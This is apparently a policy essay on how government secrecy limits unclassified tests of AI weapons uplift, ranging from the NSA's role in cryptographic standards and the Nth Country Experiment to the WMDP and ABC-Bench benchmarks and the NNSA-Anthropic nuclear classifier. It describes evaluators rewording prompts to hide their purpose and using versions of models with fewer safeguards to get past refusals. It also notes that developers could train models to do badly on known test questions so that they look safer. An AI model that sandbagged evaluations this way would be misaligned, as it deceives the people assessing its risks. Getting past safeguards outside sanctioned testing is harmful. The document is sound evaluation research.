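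The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and there were good reasons for doing so. The agency knew far more about elliptic curves than NIST, which had no specialist in them at the time, and its advice had improved earlier standards. But the NSA also broke codes for a living. It could recommend a design because the design was secure or because only the NSA could defeat it, and NIST lacked the expertise to tell which. (The NSA now sits on the TRAINS taskforce for AI testing too.)

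NIST staff later told reviewers for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that the staff had asked themselves whether the algorithm had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one. Felten suggested that NIST could have chosen the algorithm's points by a public random procedure. Nobody would then have had to trust the NSA's motives, and the NSA would have had no secret to reveal.

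### Computer export thresholds

During the Cold War, the US tried to keep powerful computers away from its adversaries, partly to slow their work on nuclear weapons and codebreaking. From 1991, its main measure of a computer's power was "composite theoretical performance", which gave the machine's maximum speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Officials used this figure as a proxy for what a foreign government might do with the machine, such as design a better weapon.

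By 1995 the threshold for the strictest controls was 1,500 Mtops, and ordinary products were starting to pass it. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee complained to him that the company's workstations had passed the supercomputer limit then in force.

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study to put the threshold on a firmer footing. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, began with three conditions that had to hold for the controls to make sense. Some important military problems had to require powerful computers, some hostile countries had to be capable of working on those problems, and the US had to be able to control the machines. From these they derived two bounds:

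- The lower bound was the most powerful computing that the US could no longer keep from spreading. They estimated it from the size, price, sales channels and numbers of machines on the market, and from what Russia, China and India could build themselves. In mid-1995 it was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops.
- The upper bound was the speed needed by the least demanding important application above that level. One cluster of research applications began at about 7,000 Mtops, and a cluster of military operations at about 10,000.

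Any threshold between the bounds was defensible. If the bounds crossed, the policy would lose its justification, because every machine worth controlling would already be beyond control. The lower bound was rising fast, and Goodman and colleagues expected it to exceed 16,000 Mtops before the end of the decade.

The upper bound was harder to find. The Defense Department had data on about 700 applications, but the data mostly recorded which computers engineers had or wanted. The three researchers needed to know the slowest computer that would be adequate for each application. Engineers rarely consider that question, and the researchers had only about three months to ask it.

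The answers they did get weakened the case for the policy. Lockheed scientists estimated that a machine of 0.8 Mtops, less than a thousandth of the 1995 export threshold, would have been just enough to design the F-117A stealth aircraft. The builders of the first nuclear weapons had used mechanical calculators because electronic computers didn't yet exist. For a country starting from nothing, expertise and materials mattered far more than computing speed, so denying it a supercomputer would not have stopped it.

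Faster computers could help a country that already had nuclear weapons and the results of past tests to improve its designs or maintain confidence in old ones. But this benefit depended heavily on data that the Mtops figure didn't measure.

In January 1996 the government raised the thresholds, relying largely on this study. Companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence to civilian customers in countries such as China and Russia, while the limit for military customers was 2,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's audit office, found serious gaps in the study's reasoning. The study offered no solid evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable, and its cut-offs were vague. It also described only American military uses, although the government had asked what countries of concern could do. The study's lead author explained that the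 government didn't collect that information systematically.

GAO criticized the government as well. Officials had made no threat assessment and couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 Mtops for military customers. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how particular countries could use such computers in nuclear weapons work, but it played no part in the decision. The department finished a study of the question in June 1998, two and a half years after the decision. It concluded that China's programme would gain most from faster computers, and that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs a new nuclear state would probably build.

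Some of the missing knowledge existed inside the government but never reached the people setting the threshold. Goodman and colleagues had official sponsors and interviewed weapons engineers, but they still didn't learn the facts that mattered most.

By 2000 technology had undermined the measure itself, because countries of concern could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that performed above the level the export rules allowed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective for that reason. In January 2002 the president announced that the threshold for China, India and Russia would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 Mtops. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the official justification focused on how widely available such computers were. That justification addresses whether the US can control a machine, but not what somebody could do with it.

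In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced Mtops with "adjusted peak performance":

**Adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed)**

Peak speed here means the maximum rate of 64-bit or longer arithmetic. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which are specialized for long lists of numbers, and 0.3 for others. This was a better measure of a computer, but it still did not show whether a weapons programme lacked computing power.

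### False alarms and false comfort

Outsiders started with nearly the same evidence about DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Both designs contained unexplained numbers, the NSA was involved in both, and a trapdoor was plausible. The numbers protected users in DES but probably exposed them in Dual_EC_DRBG. Outsiders could not have distinguished the two cases by testing harder at the time, because the difference was why someone had chosen the numbers.

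Treating every such suspicion as true would also have done harm. Anyone who distrusted the DES tables and replaced them with random ones would have made the cipher much easier to break. Dropping Dual_EC_DRBG would have done very little harm by comparison, since the same standard offered three other generators. NIST could have dropped it after the 2007 warning without deciding whether the warning was correct.

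The computer thresholds overstated the risk of selling ordinary workstations, and gave false comfort to anyone who assumed that a country without fast computers couldn't design a weapon. An unclassified AI evaluation is more like these thresholds than like the argument about the DES key. A key that is too short is reason enough to worry, whatever else is true of the cipher. But a high score on a chemistry test is worrying, and a low one reassuring, only if chemistry knowledge is what the would-be weapon maker lacks.

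Skipjack was the only case in which a cleared panel examined the secret design and reported publicly on it. Its members could say that the cipher was a serious design, which nobody outside could have established in 1993. But most of their confidence came from the NSA's account of how careful it had been. The chip already gave the government a copy of every key, so the NSA had little reason to weaken Skipjack, and its account was decent evidence. A panel reviewing Dual_EC_DRBG would have been in a much worse position, because it would have needed to know how the NSA chose P and Q, and the NSA could have left that out of the briefing.

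## How much of what a weapons programme needs is secret?

A nuclear weapons programme depends on a good deal of secret knowledge, and a biological or chemical one on much less. Hackers also use secrets, but other people may soon discover the same ones. All these fields also require things that no document can supply, such as plutonium or practical skill. An unclassified test may therefore cover most of the written knowledge in biology but miss the important part of nuclear weapons design.

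### Nuclear secrets in practice

The legal definition of Restricted Data is very broad, but officials keep only part of what it covers secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether new information that fits the definition should stay secret. The director considers, among other things, whether experts already know the information and whether it would help terrorists or a foreign weapons programme. The director can't classify the information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret.

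The director starts from published presumptions that basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how factories make nuclear material are open, while detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making the material are secret. A single subject can therefore include both open and secret information, and a test-writer may stray from one into the other without noticing.

Stricter rules apply when the information comes from a private person with no government contract. Only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can classify it, in writing, and the Department of Energy must then publish a notice, which needn't give any details. According to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, the department adopted this procedure in 1998 after public interest groups objected to classifying private work at all. The first notice was the department's *Record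 of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), which covered a privately developed way of enriching uranium. The owners didn't contest it. The department's classification director later told Secrecy News of at least one other private case, so the government does use this power, but rarely.

A rule that the Department of Energy (2026) issued in May would make these regulations expire in July 2031 unless the department renewed them. The Atomic Energy Act would stay in force.

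A leak doesn't automatically declassify Restricted Data. People with access to it mustn't confirm or correct what they read in the open literature, because their comments would tell readers which parts to believe. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for document reviewers, warns that when an American expert analyses a foreign nuclear programme, even a "simple statement on the viability of the design" could reveal enough to count as Restricted Data. Grading a model's answer can amount to making such a statement.

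### Can a model's answer be born secret?

*AI "Born Secret"?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources. The paper distinguishes models that a company runs on its own servers from models whose weights anyone can download. A company can filter the answers of a model it hosts, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Downloadable weights might themselves be secret from the moment training put the information into them, and nobody could recall them after release.

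Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that the law would hold such a model liable, which seems too confident. The Act punishes people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the information will be used to do so. They reply that AI companies have publicly warned about this danger and could hardly claim not to know about it. That is a fair point about the companies' knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether a privately built model's answer is Restricted Data before the energy secretary has decided anything. Officials would probably say it is if it matches something the government already classifies, but the regulation seems to require a written decision first if the answer is new.

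Officials have published little that would settle how much of what a weapons programme needs is secret. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns staff that AI tools may produce "controlled information" and tells them to handle such output like any other data spill. It gives no test for when an answer becomes Restricted Data.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticized a filter that Anthropic developed with the NNSA to catch dangerous nuclear conversations with its Claude models. She argued that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the filter to stop. A model can't recite a document it has never seen, but the regulations warn that the open literature may contain information that is still classified, and a model trained on that literature may have absorbed some of it. People have also worked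 out secrets from public facts, and two well-documented cases give some idea of how far they can get.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design one using only unclassified information (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019). Four countries had tested a bomb by then, and American officials were worried about the next, or "Nth", country.

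The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has published what survives of the laboratory's reports. Two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive force that a small country could build in small numbers. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers.

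The laboratory isolated them from its weapons designers. A supervising committee dealt with them only in writing, because a facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. They still needed security clearances, since any weapon design they produced would be secret by law.

The project took three years, not the one the laboratory had expected, and about three person-years of work. By April 1967 the physicists had a final design, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device. Evaluators then put the design through a hypothetical test. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

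The experiment is good evidence that secrecy alone didn't stop capable physicists from designing a weapon on paper in the 1960s. For people like them, the chance of success at that stage was already high without an AI model, so a model could add little except speed. The experiment is much weaker evidence about anyone else. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. There was also only one team, and nobody built the device.

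The team also chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two critics at the laboratory pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. If so, the experiment may have overstated the time a country would need.

Outsiders can't check the verdict either. When Frank introduced a later briefing, he said the only unclassified facts were that the physicists had used open sources and that they had succeeded. Government reviewers have since blacked out nearly all the technical content of the reports, including the list of public works the physicists read.

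### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. In February 1979 the editors sent the draft to the Energy Department for fact-checking. The department replied that the draft contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

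In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that some of the information had appeared in scattered public sources, but found that nobody had published a correct description of the American design. He also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions.

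Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by sparing it some approaches that don't work. He didn't think it would let somebody build one in a basement. A country would still need advanced industry and resourceful scientists. This was a fairly careful claim about uplift, since he named the actor and the benefit. His evidence was sworn statements from eminent experts who disagreed with each other.

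The secret came out anyway. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University. After another newspaper published a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, the government gave up its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November.

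As a result, no appeals court decided whether the government may classify information that a private citizen pieces together. The Federation of American Scientists, in a review of a history of nuclear secrecy, calls the policy of classifying private information "constitutionally questionable". By suing, the government also did some of the damage it was trying to prevent, because it signalled to foreign weapons scientists that Morland's account was worth reading.

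### Why fissile material may matter more than knowledge

The Nth Country physicists spent about three person-years on their design. The plant to make the plutonium would have cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus about $10 million a year for uranium and the wages of several hundred people. Frank's report called plutonium production the weapon's main expense. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium) the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

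Somebody can copy a design for free, but plutonium has to be produced, and governments can guard it, count it and inspect the places where it is made. If a group has a 1% chance of obtaining enough material, its chance of building a weapon can't exceed 1%, however good its design is.

Knowledge can still affect that 1%, because making the material takes knowledge too. The Department of Energy keeps many production details secret for this reason. Design knowledge becomes much more important if a government already has a stock of plutonium or a terrorist group steals some. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought that a technically savvy terrorist group with a lot of resources could build a weapon.

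### Biology, chemistry and practised hands

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave federally funded basic research open unless the government formally classifies it. In December 2011 government advisers asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but they had no power to require it. In March 2012 they reversed their recommendation, and both journals published revised papers that included the methods. Most of the chemistry behind chemical weapons is also old and published, and the treaty that bans these weapons lists the main agents and ingredients publicly so that governments can control them.

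The secrets in these fields are mostly about people and defences. Governments classify their assessments of who could carry out an attack, their intelligence on foreign programmes, and some of their own test results. Around 1999, for example, a Pentagon agency had a team in Nevada build a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The team made harmless bacteria. The public learned of the project only when *New York Times* reporters revealed it in 2001.

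Many researchers think the larger barrier is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and working with others and find hard to write down. Nuclear designers have made a similar point. In the Nth Country briefings, Frank disputed the common belief that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper, saying that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

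Some of the best evidence comes from the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history. In the 1980s the Soviet Union set up a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce an anthrax weapon that military laboratories had already developed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed veterans of the programme, found that the plant needed about five years to get the process working, even though it had written procedures and experienced staff from the older sites. But a group planning a single attack would need much less than the industrial quantities the Soviet Union wanted, so five years is a poor estimate of how long it would take.

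Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but its attacks with them caused no known deaths. It had more success with the nerve agent sarin, killing eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members in prison, concluded that such a group would find chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones.

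Aum's failures had several causes, though people often cite them as proof that reading isn't enough. Scientists who later examined the anthrax the group sprayed in Tokyo found a harmless vaccine strain. That could reflect missing material, bad management, or ignorance that a knowledgeable adviser would have corrected, and only some of these are failures of tacit knowledge.

The dispute over AI depends on how much tacit knowledge could be written down. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes knowledge that people could explain but haven't from skill that the body has to learn. A model can help with the first by answering a beginner's follow-up questions or suggesting from a photograph what went wrong, but it can't supply the physical skill. In a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that AI companies rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because people have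 carried out demanding technical projects without earlier hands-on training and models can coach them through the steps. Sceptics reply that written advice doesn't replace a working team with years of practice. The Soviet and Japanese cases can't settle this, because nobody in either had a tutor available at any hour.

### Secrets that expire

In hacking, the most valuable secrets are often zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws in software that its maker doesn't know about. Intelligence agencies collect some of them, and US officials from several agencies meet to decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying.

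Once the maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a fix, and the flaw loses value as people install the fix. In a 2017 study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 tools for exploiting such flaws and found an average life of 6.9 years before public disclosure. The study predates AI systems that can search large amounts of code for flaws, so the average is probably shorter now.

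A software flaw can remain dangerous after it is disclosed. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that the NSA had been exploiting. A month later somebody published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and in May criminals and spies could still use the tool against any computer whose owner hadn't installed the fix. The WannaCry attack that month used it and disrupted British hospitals.

A model can find an undisclosed software flaw by examining the software, and anyone with a copy of the software can then test whether the attack works. There is no similarly convenient check for nuclear weapons.

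### When public facts add up to a secret

US officials can classify a collection of facts even when every fact in it is public. Suppose one notice gives a supply ship's sailing date, and another lists an army unit's equipment as its cargo. Neither reveals much, but together they show when the unit is leaving.

Under the general rule, which NASA repeats in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), a collection can be classified only if it reveals an additional connection that itself qualifies as classified and that the separate items don't reveal. The nuclear regulations distinguish two cases. In classification by association, a few facts combine into a secret statement, as with the ship. In classification by compilation, a large number of similar items becomes sensitive because of how they are selected or arranged, or because the set is so complete. The blacked-out reading list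 from the Nth Country Experiment may be an example of compilation, since each work on it was public but the list would show a newcomer which ones to read.

Classifying a collection of public items doesn't stop an adversary from putting the same items together. The practice makes most sense when selecting the items takes rare skill or a lot of work. Cheap computing had already reduced that work before chatbots existed. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to consider compilation because of the volume of data it was storing and sending.

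A language model reduces the need for skill as well. It can sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones across thousands of documents, which is much of what Warren credited Morland with doing. It can also produce a different collection for every user, so officials have no single document to review. The Department of Energy already tells its staff to judge prompts both individually and together, because a series of innocuous questions may disclose something that no single question does.

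Whether a compilation of public information can be classified depends on the field and on who compiles it. Outside the nuclear field, officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private company's model could therefore assemble an alarming summary of published biology without creating a classified document. But a government testing office produces its own questions and answer keys. If it wrote 500 individually harmless questions that together covered every difficult step towards a weapon, officials could classify the set, because the choice of questions would show which steps were difficult.

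The table gives the usual position in each field, though there are exceptions in every cell.

| Field | Mostly published | Mostly secret | Materials and hands-on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Basic physics, civilian reactors, general accounts of how nuclear material is made | Detailed designs, critical production steps, weaknesses of US weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium, large factories, engineering experience |
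| Biological | Most research methods and results | Threat assessments, some test results, intelligence on foreign programmes | Suitable organisms, laboratory practice, a team that works well together |
| Chemical | The underlying chemistry, the treaty's lists of agents and ingredients | Threat assessments, some test results, intelligence on foreign programmes | Controlled ingredients, equipment, experience of production and safe handling |
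| Cyber | Disclosed flaws, many attack tools and techniques | Undisclosed flaws, intelligence agencies' tools, details of particular targets | Few special materials, but access to the target and practice at operating unnoticed |

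## How are tests built when secrets must stay out?

Evaluators keep secrets out of a test by asking about open knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous knowledge. They then argue that a model good at one is probably good at the other. They usually start from a threat model, divide it into stages and pick the stages they can test openly. They write tasks for those stages, measure how well people do on them, remove sensitive items and keep some of the rest private. Then they run the model, score its answers and decide how much to publish. Evaluators with full access to the secrets would follow the same steps but have better information at almost every one.

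Official guidance on building these tests is voluntary and fairly general. NIST divides its draft guide to benchmarks, AI 800-2, into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, working through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They advise evaluators to define what they want to measure and to record whether a benchmark measures it directly, predicts it, or is only related to it. A weapons benchmark is usually only related, because evaluators can't have a model help build a weapon and then test the weapon. They then have to defend the relationship with threat models and expert knowledge, and secrecy limits both.

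### From a threat model to a list of questions

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the early steps of building a benchmark for weapons made from bacteria. The team began with a rough outline of what an attacker would have to do, which ten biosecurity experts corrected. The final outline has nine categories, including deciding to seek a weapon, producing it and avoiding the authorities, and 27 elements within them. The experts then listed 117 tasks and marked each as essential or merely helpful.

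Next, seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The researchers included beginners because they think small groups with few skills are more likely than governments to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model. They dropped duplicates, questions that anyone could easily answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

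In a second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts by gathering new ones online, red-teaming models and searching existing benchmarks. They kept 1,010 that were not duplicates, passed quality checks and seemed able to reveal uplift. They define uplift as how far a model outperforms another source of information, such as a search engine, which is narrower than a person's improved chance of success.

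Linking each question to a task guards against a misleading average. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that looks harmless because it scores only 25%, but whose correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons task.

Test developers without secret information can identify essential tasks but often can't tell how hard they are. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who develops these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so developers have to reason from past cases. The experts Ackerman and colleagues worked with had current or former ties to bodies such as the FBI's weapons-of-mass-destruction directorate and the National Intelligence Council, and may have known more than they could write down. A developer with access to intelligence on foreign programmes could check the list of tasks against the points where real programmes got stuck.

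### The stages that drop out

Evaluators rarely test a whole pathway. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) chose three tasks for *ABC-Bench* that correspond to steps towards obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence, and they note that other steps remain untested. Some gaps are deliberate. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) limited the questions about releasing a pathogen in *The WMDP Benchmark* because more might have helped an attacker.

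Gaps of this kind matter a great deal if one of the missing stages is a bottleneck, meaning a stage that the actor must complete and can't complete unaided. An attacker who has to complete every stage succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the chances at each one, given success at the earlier ones:

**P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

Suppose evaluators can openly test three stages of a weapons pathway, and a model raises a beginner's chance of success at each from 50% to 90%. The chance of completing all three rises from about 13% to 73%. A fourth stage is too sensitive to test openly, and the model doesn't help with it. If the beginner has a 50% chance at the fourth stage, the uplift over the whole pathway is about 30 percentage points. If the chance is 1%, the uplift is only 0.6 points. The open test gives the same result in both cases, and only someone who understands the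 fourth stage can tell which case applies.

### Questions close to the dangerous ones

Li and colleagues first released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) as a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Of these, 2,225 concern hacking, 1,520 biology and 412 chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

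The questions test knowledge close to hazardous knowledge. Some cover precursors, which people learn on the way to something more dangerous. Others cover neighbouring topics in the same field that are just safe enough to discuss. The rest cover components, such as one of the techniques that a cyberweapon combines. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

Suppose a guild of piano tuners keeps secret its technique for freeing a seized pin. An outsider can still write questions about tuning levers, string tension and ordinary stiff pins. A model that fails all of them probably doesn't know the guild's technique, but one that passes may or may not know it.

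Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about weapons. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence. They also designed WMDP to test "unlearning", which removes a subject from a model after training. Their unlearning method cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, but they warn that it doesn't stop people from teaching the subject back to a model whose weights they can download. A low score after unlearning is therefore weaker evidence that a model can't help an attacker than a low score from a model that never learned the subject.

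Outsiders also struggle to write good wrong answers for multiple-choice questions, because these need to tempt people who know a little. Weapons scientists may know from secret tests which plausible approaches fail. Judge Warren thought Morland's article was dangerous partly because it could spare a country those failures. A test-writer who doesn't know which approaches fail may mark a textbook answer as correct when a specialist would know that it doesn't work.

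### How well people do on the same tasks

Evaluators who want to discuss uplift need a beginner baseline at least as much as an expert one, though experts are the more obvious people to recruit. An expert baseline shows whether a model has reached a professional's level, but evaluators need beginners' scores to see how far it exceeds the people it might help.

For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues hired biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience who could also program. The biologists had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and weren't allowed to use AI. They averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks, and the AI models beat the median expert on each.

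This comparison probably overstates how well the models do against experts. The experts spent 175 hours on about 35 attempts, an average close to the five-hour limit, so many of them may have run out of time. Some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology. A biologist with a week and help from a professional programmer would surely do better, and a serious weapons project could easily arrange both.

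A single baseline can't represent every attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user and levels of expertise. A lone actor may gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while an organized group can pool its skills and put the same information to more use. States may gain less in relative terms because they start with more. Students can stand in for lone beginners, but evaluators have no public stand-in for a state weapons programme. Measuring uplift itself also requires trials in which only some participants get the model.

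### Removing sensitive questions

After drafting a test, evaluators look for questions that would be dangerous or illegal to publish. Li and colleagues asked experts to flag sensitive questions and immediately dropped every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those fields. Outside lawyers then checked the benchmark against the Export Administration Regulations and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control military equipment and technical data.

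The experts used their own judgment about what was sensitive, so they would miss material whose importance they didn't know. A government reviewer with access to secrets could catch more but couldn't always explain a deletion, and the test-writer might learn something from the deletion itself. If a weapons laboratory returned 94 of 100 questions, for example, the writer would have good reason to look harder at the missing six.

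Ackerman and colleagues published their categories and elements but restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because the tasks together might serve as a "blueprint" for an attack. Officials use similar reasoning when they classify a compilation of public facts, but this private team restricted its list voluntarily. As a result, outsiders cannot check whether the list is complete.

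Review also changes what the test measures. Li and colleagues removed 122 of their biology questions, about 7%, as too sensitive. Those were presumably among the most relevant to weapons, so the public test leans towards safer knowledge than the full set did.

### Public questions and private ones

When a test's questions are published, an outside microbiologist can object that an answer is wrong or that a question has nothing to do with weapons, and other researchers can repeat the test on a new model. But published questions can leak into training data, and a model may then memorize the answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

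Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It scores about 70%. If it has also memorized a web page that gives the answers to a random 40% of the questions, its score rises to 82%, although it knows no more about the subject.

If a test of dangerous knowledge is published, a model may memorize the answers and look more dangerous than it is. A developer who knows the questions can also make a model look safer than it is, by training it to do badly on them or to unlearn the particular topics they cover while leaving related knowledge in place. Readers can't tell whether a public benchmark exaggerates or understates the danger from a model without knowing how its developer trained it.

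Evaluators can keep some or all of the questions private, which the International Network says reduces the risk of contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text. Private questions also need protection during the test, since a developer that hosts the model may be able to record them.

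A private set can also show whether the public questions are good proxies. Li and colleagues gave their 122 sensitive questions to two models, before and after unlearning, and found that each model scored about as well on them as on the public biology questions. They concluded that WMDP was a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The evidence is encouraging but thin. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is:

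**Margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

For a score of 70% on 122 questions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so a meaningful difference could go undetected. The same project also wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and for the same threat model. The result supports using the public questions to estimate knowledge of more sensitive open material, but it can't show that they predict knowledge of secrets the writers never saw.

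### Running the model with fewer safeguards

A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have answered. Liu and colleagues asked models to design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' safety screening. They worded the prompt to hide its purpose, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 still refused every time. They adjusted the scores for refusals and marked those with many refusals as unreliable, but no adjustment can produce a score for a model that never answers.

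Evaluators therefore try to get a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. They may also change the prompts to reduce refusals or make the task clearer. The International Network advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. It also warns against tuning the prompts so closely to the test that the score no longer reflects the model's general ability.

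Secret knowledge would help at this step too. A weapons scientist might notice that a mostly wrong answer contained one important idea, and ask the model to develop it. An evaluator who didn't recognize the idea would probably record a failure and move on.

### Turning answers into a score

Computers can score multiple-choice answers instantly and some practical tasks almost as easily. In one ABC-Bench task, the model writes code for a laboratory robot, and a program checks whether the code runs, measures the right volumes and moves the right liquids. Liu and colleagues also ran scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers suspect this was because an assistant kept showing the model its error messages until the code ran, whereas in the simulation the model didn't always check its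 own work. The automated score therefore probably understated what the model could do with a little human help.

The International Network warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to favour tasks that a machine can mark. It recommends comparing automated scores with human judgments on a sample of answers. But human graders can't confirm that an answer would work if that depends on classified information they can't access.

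An overall score also depends on how many questions the writers happened to produce on each topic. In the first version of WMDP, 130 of the 412 chemistry questions cover general knowledge and only 20 cover purification. A model could get every purification question wrong and still score 95% in chemistry. Reporting each topic separately avoids that problem, but scores on topics with few questions are imprecise. A score of 80% on 20 questions has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

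NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is the score on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is the score to expect on the wider range of similar questions from which they came. Generalized accuracy is usually closer to what a government wants to know, but it still covers only the kinds of questions the test's writers could produce. No statistical method can extend the result to a secret step that only someone with access would think to ask about.

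### The NNSA and Anthropic classifier

Officials can contribute secret expertise to an open test by sharing their judgments without their reasons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced the nuclear filter that Heidy Khlaaf criticized, a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign. NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then listed warning signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about subjects such as nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

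The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, they tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, which protected the privacy of real users. The NNSA compared the classifier's scores with the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

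Anthropic's staff could learn that a certain kind of question was worrying without learning why. Similarly, an exporter of an encryption product learns which export-control entry applies to it but not what the NSA knows about breaking it. Anthropic's staff also couldn't tell whether the NNSA had left out the most revealing warning signs because it had to keep them classified.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (0.038 ÷ 0.052) were harmful. At that ratio, a set of 300 would include only about 80 benign prompts.

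The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 prompts, but its true rate could still be nearly 4%, and even a much lower rate would matter in ordinary use. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then in a million conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic did find false alarms once it began monitoring some real conversations, including some where users were only discussing events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

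The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is evidence that it works outside the original test, though Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic.

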